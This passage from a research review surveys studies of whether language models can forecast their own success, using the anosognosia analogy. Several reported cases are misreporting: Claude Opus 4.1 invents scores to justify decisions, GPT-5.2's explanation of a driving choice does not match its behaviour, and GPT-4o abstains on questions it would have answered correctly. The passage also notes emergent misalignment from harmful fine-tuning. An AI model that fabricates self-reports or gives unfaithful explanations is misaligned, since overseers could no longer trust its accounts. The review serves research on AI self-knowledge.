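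| After the work, looking for bugs | 61%; 0.55 | 62%; 0.57 | 47%; 0.64 |

Before the work, Gemini's copies put their chance of success at 99% on average, which left almost no room for their estimates to differ between tasks. After the work, they estimated 77%, but the actual success rate was 22%.

For all three models, the AUROC was higher before the work than after it, even though the later copies had more information. With only 100 tasks, this could be chance. GPT's 95% intervals overlap, running from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution draws attention away from what makes the task hard. One task was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Before the work, one copy estimated a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on the exact name of a setting it couldn't look up. Another copy estimated 82%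 after seeing the finished change, but the change failed.

The forecasts fell partway through the work, and Claude's ended up below its real success rate. The drop doesn't seem to reflect growing awareness of trouble, because the forecasts fell about as far on attempts that succeeded as on those that failed. Claude's fell further on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points).

The instruction to look for bugs lowered the final forecasts by 12 to 15 points. GPT's forecasts fell equally for good and bad solutions, so subtracting a fixed amount from them would have had the same effect. Gemini's and Claude's fell more for bad solutions, as real scrutiny should make them do, but neither difference was statistically significant.

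The Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested became more confident during a task, whereas these copies became less confident. The Sonnet models were judging work they were still doing, while the copies were reading a record of the work, a little like the patients who watched themselves on video. The outside view seems to have helped those patients, but it lowered the copies' confidence without making them better at spotting failures. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so the change of viewpoint may not explain the contrast.

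### Asking about effort instead of confidence

In *Beyond Confidence* (May 2026), Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues asked models about more than their confidence. They gave 12 models 38 tasks in eight areas, including coding, mathematics, science and understanding people. After each answer, the model rated six things from 1 to 10: the effort the task took, its understanding of the task, its ability, how pleasant the task was, its self-esteem, and how relevant the task was to its goals. These six dimensions come from cognitive appraisal theory, a psychological theory of how people evaluate situations. The model rated its confidence last, so that this rating could not influence the others.

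Effort and ability were usually the best predictors of failure. The best single rating beat confidence by 7 to 10 points of AUROC on average, depending on model type and task difficulty. Part of that gain is automatic, since the best of seven ratings can't be worse than any one of them. But effort also improved the predictions when the researchers added it to confidence, and picking the best rating doesn't explain that improvement. Effort worked best on reasoning tasks, while confidence and ability worked best on recall tasks. Pleasantness, self-esteem and goal relevance added little.

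Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that models' ratings of effort were less optimistic than their ratings of confidence. This result is harder to interpret because the researchers had to convert the effort ratings into probabilities of success, and the size of the error depends partly on how they did that.

Some results hint that the ratings reflect the model as well as the task. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks. Ratings of effort and ability also predicted failure after the researchers controlled for answer length and outside ratings of each task's difficulty. But each model gave these ratings after writing its answer, so it could have picked up signs of difficulty from that text, much as a model can infer its temperature setting from its own output. An outside reader might have picked up the same signs.

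Asking about effort also helped when done before the model answered. On the hard tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was right 28% of the time when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, it was right on 32% of the questions it chose to answer. That figure rose to 35% if it first considered its confidence, and to 39% if it first considered the effort required. Gemini 3.0 Flash hardly improved.

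Some patients with anosognosia also acknowledge more of their impairment when the examiner rephrases the question. One overconfident answer is therefore poor evidence that a patient or model can't report the relevant information in response to any question.

### Results from the second half of 2026

Newer models are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) asked three models to forecast their success at command-line tasks. On the easier of two sets, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points, and two much smaller models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, by 22 and 38 points. On the harder set, all three lowered their forecasts, but their success fell more, widening the gaps to 15, 24 and 41 points.

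Two of the tasks they describe show that a model's forecast can match its own abilities on one task but not on another. On the first task, Qwen forecast an 18% chance of success and GLM forecast 96%. Qwen then solved it in one of 32 attempts and GLM in 29, so each forecast roughly matched that model's results. On the second task, both models forecast 88%, but GLM succeeded 26 times and Qwen never did. Qwen's forecast could have come from a general impression of the task, or of what AI systems can do, rather than from anything about its own abilities.

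*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case close to the worked example. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. It gave a probability for each one in August 2026 and worked on them until 1 September. The researchers excluded 13 problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. For the other 87, the average forecast was 61.7%, and the model solved nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, again worse than always forecasting 50%, but its AUROC was 0.714. It solved three of the eight problems it had rated between 80% and 89%, and only two of the 42 it had rated below 60%.

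The study's design accounts for part of this overconfidence. The request ruled out forecasts below 50%, and a list of the problems the model rates most promising will include many whose chances it has overrated. The ranking is also less reliable than the AUROC suggests, because one argument settled two of the nine solved problems and another settled three, leaving fewer than nine independent successes. Even so, Khaitan and colleagues identify a recurring mistake that resembles the one in the dark-mode task. The model gave high forecasts when it had a plausible route to a proof, then could not complete the last steps.

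How well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones varies a good deal between tasks and models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit from September, asked models how confident they were in answers they had just given. GPT-5.6 Sol put nearly all its answers in the top confidence band. In one condition, its confidence in that band averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of those answers were right. Claude Fable 5 spread its answers over more of the scale. In October, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested models on an unusual task, judging an author's age from a piece of writing. Confidence had a weak positive correlation with being right for Fable 5 (0.12), almost none for GPT-5.6 Sol (−0.02) and a weak negative one for Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.14). The models' average confidence ranged from 62% to 88%, so stated confidence indicated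 more about which model was answering than about whether the answer was right.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 100 household tasks in a simulated home. Before each task, the model listed the requirements it would meet and stated its confidence in that list, then updated both as it worked. At the start, the models forecast nearly complete success. Their forecasts gradually fell towards the actual result but were generally still too high at the end.

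In the simulated home, all eight models made more accurate forecasts after the work than before it, which was not true of the forecasts about software. This is probably because the models in the home could see the results of their actions, while the copies that judged software could not run it.

The initial forecasts had high AUROCs, from 0.72 to 0.87. But the tasks ranged from simple gestures to long sequences of chores, and a model needs little self-knowledge to see that the chores are riskier. For forecasts made during the work, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that a score pooled over many steps reflects the difficulty of the task and the stage of the work as well as foresight. Yang and colleagues also calculated the AUROC within single attempts, where it ranged from 0.70 to 0.87. This removes differences between tasks but not the effect of time, since a model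 can become both more confident and more accurate simply because less of the task remains.

### Overconfidence in healthy people

Healthy people are overconfident too, so overconfidence alone is not enough to diagnose anosognosia. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reviews evidence that people expect to finish tasks sooner than they do, act more generously than they do, and carry out plans they later drop. The usual explanation is that people imagine their plan working and set aside their experience of similar plans that failed. Outsiders tend to make less optimistic and more accurate predictions, but the paper studies an exception, online prediction markets, which overestimate how often people achieve their goals. Barkan and colleagues cite a comparison in which language models were about as good as people, or better, at telling which answers they would get right on trivia questions and hand-drawn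 pictures.

Models also sometimes underestimate themselves. In April 2025, Scale AI found that OpenAI's o3 answered 96.7% of a set of simple mathematics problems correctly, with an average confidence of only 84%. One explanation for both overconfidence and underconfidence is that models' forecasts change too little with difficulty, which makes them too high on hard tasks and sometimes too low on easy ones. The results on the two sets of command-line tasks fit this explanation. Researchers prefer hard tasks because they learn little from tasks that every model solves, so published results probably make overconfidence look more common than it is.

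Models can also underrate their speed. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) asked three models how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed them. GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated the time on 83% of tasks, GPT-6 Astra on 66% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 63%. People usually underestimate how long their own tasks will take. The models may partly be reciting human times, since most of what people have written about how long work takes describes human workers. But they can't simply have been repeating those times, because in a preliminary study Claude Fable 5 gave estimates about four times longer for a skilled professional than for itself.

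Some patients with anosognosia deny their own paralysis but judge another patient's correctly. Kaddour and colleagues checked for a similar difference in models by having GPT and Gemini assess each other's solutions to 25 tasks. GPT rated its own solutions 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets, so much of the overconfidence seems to be a tendency to accept plausible work from any source. The clinical parallel, if there is one, would be patients who also misjudge other people's abilities.

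Overconfidence also doesn't show which of the four explanations of a false self-report is correct. An AUROC above 0.5 is evidence that the model has some information about failure, but that information may come from the task description. A blocked signal, training that favours optimistic answers, and a general description of capable AI systems could all produce forecasts that are too high.

Resistance to evidence would be a closer match, because patients with the most severe anosognosia still deny their paralysis after an examiner has demonstrated it. Yang and colleagues describe a small example in which a DeepSeek model picked up a mop and correctly reported progress. The simulation then made it drop the mop, and the model reported that nothing had changed. It gave 99% confidence both times. When Barkan and colleagues showed models the results of their earlier attempts, some lowered their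 forecasts of success, but all remained overconfident.

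## Comparing what models say with what they choose

Some patients who deny their paralysis still avoid tasks that need two hands. A language model might similarly claim that it can do nearly everything, yet give a teammate many of the tasks it would fail. Its choices may draw on knowledge that its statements don't reflect, or it may need less evidence to hand off a task than to say it can't do it. Counting how often the model denies its limits and how often it declines tasks is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

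### Why a gap can mislead

Suppose a model says "I cannot" on 10% of the tasks it fails and 2% of the tasks it solves. When it can hand tasks over, it hands over 50% of those it fails and 22% of those it solves. Among the tasks it fails, it hands over five times as many as it says it cannot do, so it seems to know about limits that it denies having.

Signal detection theory separates how well an observer can tell two things apart from how readily the observer responds. In this case, it assumes that every task gives the model some amount of internal evidence of trouble. The amounts form one bell curve for solved tasks and another, further up the scale, for failed tasks. The model responds when the evidence passes a threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d′. If H is the response rate on failed tasks and F is the response rate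 on solved tasks, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(10%) is −1.28.

| Response | Failed tasks | Solved tasks | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "I cannot" | 10% | 2% | −1.28 − (−2.05) = 0.77 | 2.05 |
| Hands the task over | 50% | 22% | 0 − (−0.77) = 0.77 | 0.77 |

The last column gives each threshold as a distance above the centre of the curve for solved tasks. The sensitivity is the same in both rows, so a single signal could produce both the statements and the choices. The only difference is that the model needs more evidence to say it can't do a task than to hand the task over.

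Choices reveal extra knowledge only if they track failure better than statements do. If the model handed over 50% of the tasks it failed but only 5% of those it solved, the d′ of its choices would be 1.64. Lowering the threshold for saying "I cannot" would not raise the d′ of its statements to that level. A study therefore has to report separately how often a model turns down tasks it could have solved and tasks it would have failed.

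The calculation assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) fits a version in which the widths can differ. When they do, the same signal can give somewhat different values of d′ at different thresholds, so small differences in d′ are weak evidence of a dissociation. For ratings on a scale, researchers can use a related measure, meta-d′, which *Rescaling confidence* (2026) describes as independent of response bias. Thresholds can also shift with the stakes, and *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) treats a response to risk as such a shift. A model that turns down more tasks when mistakes become more serious may be no better than before at predicting which tasks it will fail.

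### Contracts and penalties

Barkan and colleagues cast models as software contractors and offered them nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task. A correct solution earned one dollar, an incorrect one lost a dollar, and declining cost nothing. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined, with its earlier contracts, code and results still in the prompt. The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that all the original models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They ran 512 sequences, one for each possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half the contracts at each position were unsolvable and a model that accepted everything would break even on average.

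By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of what it was offered, the rate a perfect forecaster would reach. Its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate and stayed too high, but its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. In many of the other large models, acceptance also fell more than stated confidence did.

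Barkan and colleagues attribute the gap between what Sonnet says and what it chooses to risk aversion, though Sonnet also looks a little like a patient who insists that both arms work but reaches for the middle of the tray with one hand. They grouped decisions by how much money the model had at the time and found that nearly all of them fitted a simple rule of accepting a contract if the stated chance of success was above a certain cut-off. A model that is indifferent to risk would use 50%, while one that accepts only above 80% acts as if losing a dollar mattered four times as much as winning one. They used the cut-offs to infer how much each model seemed to value each level of profit, and by this measure every model was risk-averse. When the cut-off is high, a modest drop in stated confidence can push many contracts below it.

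Hidden knowledge could produce the same cut-off. A model that is indifferent to risk might report an 80% chance of success when its internal estimate is 50%. It too would accept only contracts it rated above 80%, and the calculation would label it risk-averse, so the cut-off alone cannot distinguish risk aversion from hidden knowledge. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that stated confidence may not be the "true confidence" that guides decisions.

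Two other results count against hidden knowledge. Sonnet's AUROC did not improve over the nine contracts, so experience did not make its forecasts better at picking out the tasks it would fail. Its choices also rarely departed from its forecasts. If the choices had drawn on better information than the forecasts, the two should have differed often, for example with Sonnet declining a contract it had rated highly and would have failed.

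Profits can also rise without new knowledge. Suppose the model in the worked example received these contracts. If it declined only the tasks on which it says "I cannot", it would accept 98% of the solvable contracts and 90% of the unsolvable ones, and earn four cents per contract. If it declined the tasks it hands over, it would accept 78% of the solvable contracts and 50% of the unsolvable ones, and earn 14 cents per contract with the same d′.

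The experiment was unlikely to reveal hidden knowledge, though. The model wrote its decision right after its forecast, on the same line, so the forecast could influence the decision. The instructions also told models to decline any contract they were not confident about, and to treat an accepted contract that failed as a sign of overconfidence. Sonnet may simply have followed these instructions more closely than GPT-4.1 did.

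Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found a gap in the other direction. Models earned one point for a correct answer, lost λ points for a wrong one and scored zero if they abstained. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of one point, about 91% for ten and about 99% for 100. The models answered almost every question, however large the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51%. At penalties of ten or more, only 19% of its decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence.

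Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. When the researchers applied the rule for GPT-5-nano, using its stated confidence, its average score rose from −0.688 to −0.004 (scaled for the size of the penalty). The model's stated confidence therefore contained useful information that it did not use when choosing. This is closer to anosodiaphoria, in which patients admit a deficit but do not seem to mind it, than to anosognosia.

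Models appeared cautious in Barkan's study but reckless in Wang's. The two groups tested mostly different models, but Barkan and colleagues also showed models their failures and urged them to decline doubtful work. The risk aversion they measured is probably at least partly a response to that set-up rather than a stable trait.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, separated statement and choice more cleanly. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence without knowing that a decision would follow. In a later prompt, each model saw its answer and chose whether to give it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

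A threshold could explain that difference too. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some cut-off, its confidence will predict abstention well even if it predicts correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with the probabilities the model had given to the answer options. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted abstention (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Stated confidence and abstention seem to share an influence unrelated to correctness, perhaps a general readiness to stand by an answer. The models' choices mostly matched their stated confidence, even when that confidence was wrong. They abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, but only by 3 to 26 percentage points, depending on the model and the test.

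### Games that do not ask for a self-report

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided self-reports because models have read so much introspective writing that they can imitate it. The tests borrow from research on animals, which can show uncertainty by opting out of a difficult trial. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees 50 questions, with its own answers and feedback on a fictional teammate's performance. It then answers each new question or hands it to the teammate, trying to get the team as many correct answers as possible. Ackerman had already recorded the model's answers to the same questions without a teammate.

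A model could do well by delegating questions that look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore controlled for topic, question length, answer type and, for science questions, human ratings of difficulty. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these adjustments, many of the 17 models still tended to keep questions they had previously got right and delegate those they had got wrong. The effect was small, with correlations no higher than 0.3, and few models showed it on all four question sets. Newer models generally did better.

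Past correctness is a crude measure of a model's certainty, since a model can be sure of a wrong answer or guess a right one. Ackerman also used entropy, which is low when a model gives nearly all the probability to one answer and high when it spreads the probability over several. In the best model, entropy in the original test correlated with delegation in the game at nearly 0.5. A model cannot use its final token probabilities before it has computed them, but an earlier internal signal that feeds into them could guide the choice to delegate.

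The effect could also have a more mechanical explanation, because the model's next token in the main game is either an answer or the symbol for delegating. If no answer stands out, the model may output the symbol without having monitored anything. Ackerman ran a version in which models first gave only their decision to answer or delegate, and answered afterwards. The effect shrank but generally remained.

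The signal did little to improve results. Apparent difficulty often predicted delegation just as well as entropy or correctness did. Some models delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. OpenAI's models nearly always leaned towards answering questions themselves. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5's team scored higher than its better member would have alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

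The closest result to a real dissociation comes from comparing models' choices with their stated confidence. Ackerman asked the models that reveal token probabilities how confident they were of getting each question right. In most cases, delegation choices followed entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, more closely than these ratings did, and depended less on how hard the question looked. If choices are more sensitive than statements to the model's own uncertainty, a lower threshold is not enough to explain the difference. But the comparison concerns uncertainty rather than actual failure, and entropy was a poor to moderate guide to failure (an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.75). The models also had 50 earlier questions and a teammate in the Delegate Game, but not when rating their confidence. In a simpler game, where models could pass or answer and win or lose a point, their choices depended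 more on apparent difficulty than in the Delegate Game. The context may therefore explain some of the advantage of choices over ratings.

When Ackerman did not restrict the format, Claude Opus 4.1 gave reasons for its decisions. In one reply it wrote that it had scored 22% on the first 50 questions and should delegate. In another it put its score at 64% and chose to answer. It had made up both scores, apparently either to fit the decision it then gave or as a basis for making that decision. This resembles confabulation, like Mrs. M.'s explanation for not pointing at the student.

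In the Second Chance Game, a model sees a question it has answered before but not the answer it gave. It is told that the answer was wrong and asked for a different one. To comply, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. In a comparison condition, it is told only that its response was lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but at best about half as often as they should have. A model could also change more answers by guessing, picking implausible options or answering more erratically. Ackerman could rule out all three on both multiple-choice sets only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. Those are not the models that did best at delegating, so sensing uncertainty and anticipating an answer may be separate skills.

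### When words do better than actions

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tests whether models notice when they lack information. A short story places the model in a room with a teammate and opponents, who put objects into containers. Anyone who leaves the room cannot see what happens inside. The model is then told that it will get one point for naming the contents of one container. It can ask its teammate, which loses it half a point, or pass without a penalty. Asking is correct if the model left the room while others stayed, and passing is correct if it saw everything. In a parallel task, the model decides whether its teammate needs to be told something.

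In another version, Ackerman kept the stories but replaced the action with the question "Do you know for certain what the box currently contains?" The table compares the two versions for models that had to respond without reasoning first. A model that always chose the same response would score 50%.

| Models | Own knowledge, in words | Own knowledge, in action | Teammate's knowledge, in words | Teammate's knowledge, in action |
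|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capable group | 61.5% | 53.2% | 95.0% | 89.3% |
| Weakest group | 73.8% | 39.3% | 86.4% | 44.0% |

Both groups did better in words than in action, the reverse of a patient who denies being paralysed but acts in ways that take the paralysis into account. The weakest models have trouble choosing moves in general. They also failed to act on what they could say about the teammate, and a list of who knew what barely helped them. The more capable models scored 91.9% on their own knowledge when given such a list, which reminded them that things can happen while they are out of the room. They could act on their ignorance when the prompt stated it, but rarely recognised it on their own. They recognised a teammate's ignorance much more easily, rather like the three patients in Moro's study who made mistakes about their own paralysis but not about another patient's.

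The scoring may exaggerate the models' failure to ask when they lack information. Asking loses half as many points as a correct answer earns, so it improves the expected score only if the model's old information is more likely wrong than right. A model could recognise that it was unsure and still choose not to ask, because an object usually stays where someone put it. The scoring does not explain the more capable group's low verbal scores, since models lost no points for saying "no" to the question about certainty. With reasoning switched on, some recent models did as well as people on the task. The missing knowledge is about a box in a story, so the game provides little evidence about whether models recognise the limits of their abilities.

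### Limits that models set for themselves

Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Line of Duty*, let five models decide which tasks they could do, whereas in the studies so far the researchers decided what counted as a failure. Each model wrote 450 tasks it considered feasible for itself and 450 it considered infeasible, for instance because they needed expertise it lacked, left out vital context or were unethical. It later received 400 of each in new prompts, and either did the task or declared it infeasible and gave a reason.

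The highest agreement between a model's two verdicts was 80%, which GPT-4o reached with an elaborate prompt and Mistral Large with a plain one. The verdicts therefore disagreed in at least 20% of cases, although the abstract reads as if models were unsure of their abilities more than 80% of the time. The disagreement rate overstates how often models went beyond their own stated limits, because Kale and Nadadur also counted as disagreement cases where a model rejected a task for a different reason from the one it first gave.

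Models were more likely to err by rejecting tasks they had written as feasible when the limit involved expertise, computation or logic. When the problem was missing context or ambiguity, most models were more likely to err by attempting tasks they had written as infeasible. Mistral Large rejected only 17% of its missing-context tasks for the reason it had originally given.

When a model attempts a task it had classed as infeasible, Kale and Nadadur call this conservatism, meaning that the model had underrated itself. That is true only if the model does the task well, and the study did not grade the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's list of infeasible tasks included fixing a function whose entire code was the word "ERROR". A model that tried to fix it would be claiming an ability it lacks. Some mismatches may also reflect poor task-writing, since a model trying to write an impossible task can write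 a possible one by accident.

### Disclaiming abilities that are present

Questions with known answers give clearer evidence that models can underrate themselves. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. It answered 63.7% correctly when it had to choose one. They then added a fifth option for abstaining and warned in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question did have a correct answer. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong.

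Assuming its other answers stayed the same, GPT-4o withheld about 53% of the answers it would have got right and 63% of those it would have got wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose only to 69.1%. The prompt had suggested that the right answer might be missing, so some of these abstentions may have reflected GPT-4o's judgement of the question rather than of its own knowledge.

How often a model abstains depends heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt. Under the same cautious prompt, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters abstained on only 4% of questions. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma 3 to abstain below a stated level of confidence, it almost always answered unless that level was very high. When they set the required confidence to 100% and tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction, 13 produced abstention rates above 80%. A movable threshold for abstaining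 would explain such differences, which a fixed, outdated description of what AI can do would not.

Kumaran and colleagues also shifted Gemma's confidence directly, by adding a pattern to its activations. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions at one extreme and 7.0% at the other. Its accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%, because Gemma was never good at declining the questions it would have got wrong.

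A model may also hand over a question for reasons that have little to do with what it knows. In the Delegate Game, Grok 3 passed questions to a teammate that had answered only five of 50 correctly. It sometimes included its own answer, which on factual questions often matched the one it had given when playing alone. In one case it repeated its earlier answer, "Fenerbahçe Grundig", then deferred to the teammate "to gather more data on their capabilities".

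## Asking models to predict their own behaviour

In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model has to work out how it would have answered a question so that it can answer differently. Researchers can also ask a model directly what it would do in a situation, then put it in that situation to see whether its prediction was right.

A model's forecast of its own behaviour shows privileged access, or knowledge of itself that an outside observer lacks, only if it beats the forecast of an outsider with the same information. A model that correctly predicts it will answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France has not shown such access, because anyone could have predicted that. Much of the disagreement about self-prediction stems from which outsider the researchers chose for comparison.

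### Two models predicting each other

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced this form of the test in *Looking Inward*. They showed a model a prompt, such as the start of a sentence, and asked what the second character of its response would be. For other prompts, they asked whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. They asked about a property of the response because the model could give the whole response by simply answering the prompt. The model had to reply without reasoning first.

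Without training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

Each model's predictions of its own behaviour were compared with those of a second model fine-tuned on the same examples of that behaviour. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Because each model predicted itself better than the other did, a difference in general ability can't explain the result. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 predicted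 itself only 0.8 percentage points better than a second model did.

The self-predictions also shifted when the model's behaviour changed. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, which changed how it responded to other prompts too. They did not train it on any questions about its new behaviour. On prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour more often (35.4%) than the old (21.7%), whereas a patient with an outdated self-image would predict the old behaviour more often.

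The proposed mechanism is self-simulation. When asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", the model might internally compute "Fuji" and then report the second letter. This would explain why the trained models could not predict the length of a response, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character, since a model cannot compute a long text in one internal step. The models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would give in when a user questioned their answer. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

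Simulation gives a model information that an outsider lacks, but Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that this is not enough for introspection in a strong sense. The model would also have to represent its internal states as its own, and it can run a computation and use the result without doing that. They point out that sentiment analysis also depends on internal states, and that nobody considers it introspection.

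### Outsiders that are more alike, or cheaper

Llama may predict itself better than GPT-4o does only because no other model is as similar to Llama as Llama is. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this by comparing 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers at the start of their training. They used pairs of sentences, S₁ and S₂, of which only one was grammatical. A model's preference shows in the probabilities it gives the two sentences:

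ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured one reply over the other (ΔMeta). If a model has privileged access, its ΔMeta should follow its own ΔDirect more closely than it follows the ΔDirect of a near-identical model.

The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. After the researchers controlled for similarity between models, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. The result was the same in a second experiment, where the researchers asked models which of two words better continues a text, even when the text was nonsense and had no right answer.

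However, these questions are about English, so a model can answer them from what it has read about grammar without using its own probabilities. Song and colleagues also didn't fine-tune their models, and Binder's models did poorly without fine-tuning too. The result is therefore better evidence that models don't spontaneously use their own probabilities than that they can't learn to. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile the two findings: a model predicts itself better because it has access to its own learned concepts, which doesn't require awareness of its own processing.

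The same three researchers, with Harvey Lederman, later discussed the case that Comșa and Shanahan accept as minimal introspection, in which a model estimates its own sampling temperature from text it has just written. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a person who reads a thermometer and reports a fever, as any bystander could. The paper proposes that introspection must be more reliable than any method that is open to an outsider and uses the same amount of computation or less. Without the limit on computation, an outsider could always do at least as well by running the model and observing it.

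Researchers asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and then judge whether their sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no more accurate at judging their own temperature than another model's, and did no better than chance at either.

The outside predictor can also be much simpler than a language model. In some earlier studies, models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations, which seemed to show that the models could access those activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier predicted the labels as well or better using only the input words.

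### Explanations that help an outsider

A model's explanation of its answer is also a kind of self-prediction, because it implies what the model would do in a similar case. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without seeing its explanation of the first answer. Seeing the explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors.

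As a control, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from an outsider, a model of another family that had given the same answer. The outsiders' explanations removed 28% to 33% of the errors, depending on the family, and the models' own removed 30% to 36%. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. So roughly nine tenths of the benefit came from having any plausible explanation. Some of the rest could arise because models from different families are less alike.

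Some explanations were seriously misleading. GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour on a related task. They collected odd behaviours from ordinary conversations and tested which edits to the prompt made them disappear. Gemma, for example, misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers gave the variables "max" and "min" other names. They then trained two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour, and also trained each to predict this for the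 other. In both cases, the other model's predictions were as good as the model's own.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained to explain their own internal computations did so better than other models did, even when those models were more capable. But accuracy also rose with the similarity between the explaining model and the model it explained, so this advantage may partly reflect similarity.

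### Habits that nobody described to the model

Betley and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), fine-tuned models on examples of a habit without naming it. A model trained on insecure code could then output the sentence "The code I write is insecure", despite having had no training on self-descriptions.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, found that models' descriptions of themselves can change back. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that makes models broadly harmful, then on data that reverses the effect. The harmful versions rated themselves as more harmful than the original and realigned versions did. A model that only repeated a general description of AI would have given the same rating throughout.

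It is less clear whether these models observed anything about themselves. An outsider who read the training examples could also tell that the code was insecure. Song and colleagues suggest that ordinary training text may already link insecure code with people who admit to writing it. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a very small change to a model's weights is enough to produce the effect, and that adding one fixed pattern to its activations can reproduce the behaviour in full. A single change may therefore alter both the model's behaviour and its description of itself, without the description depending on the behaviour.

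### Predicting how often, across many situations

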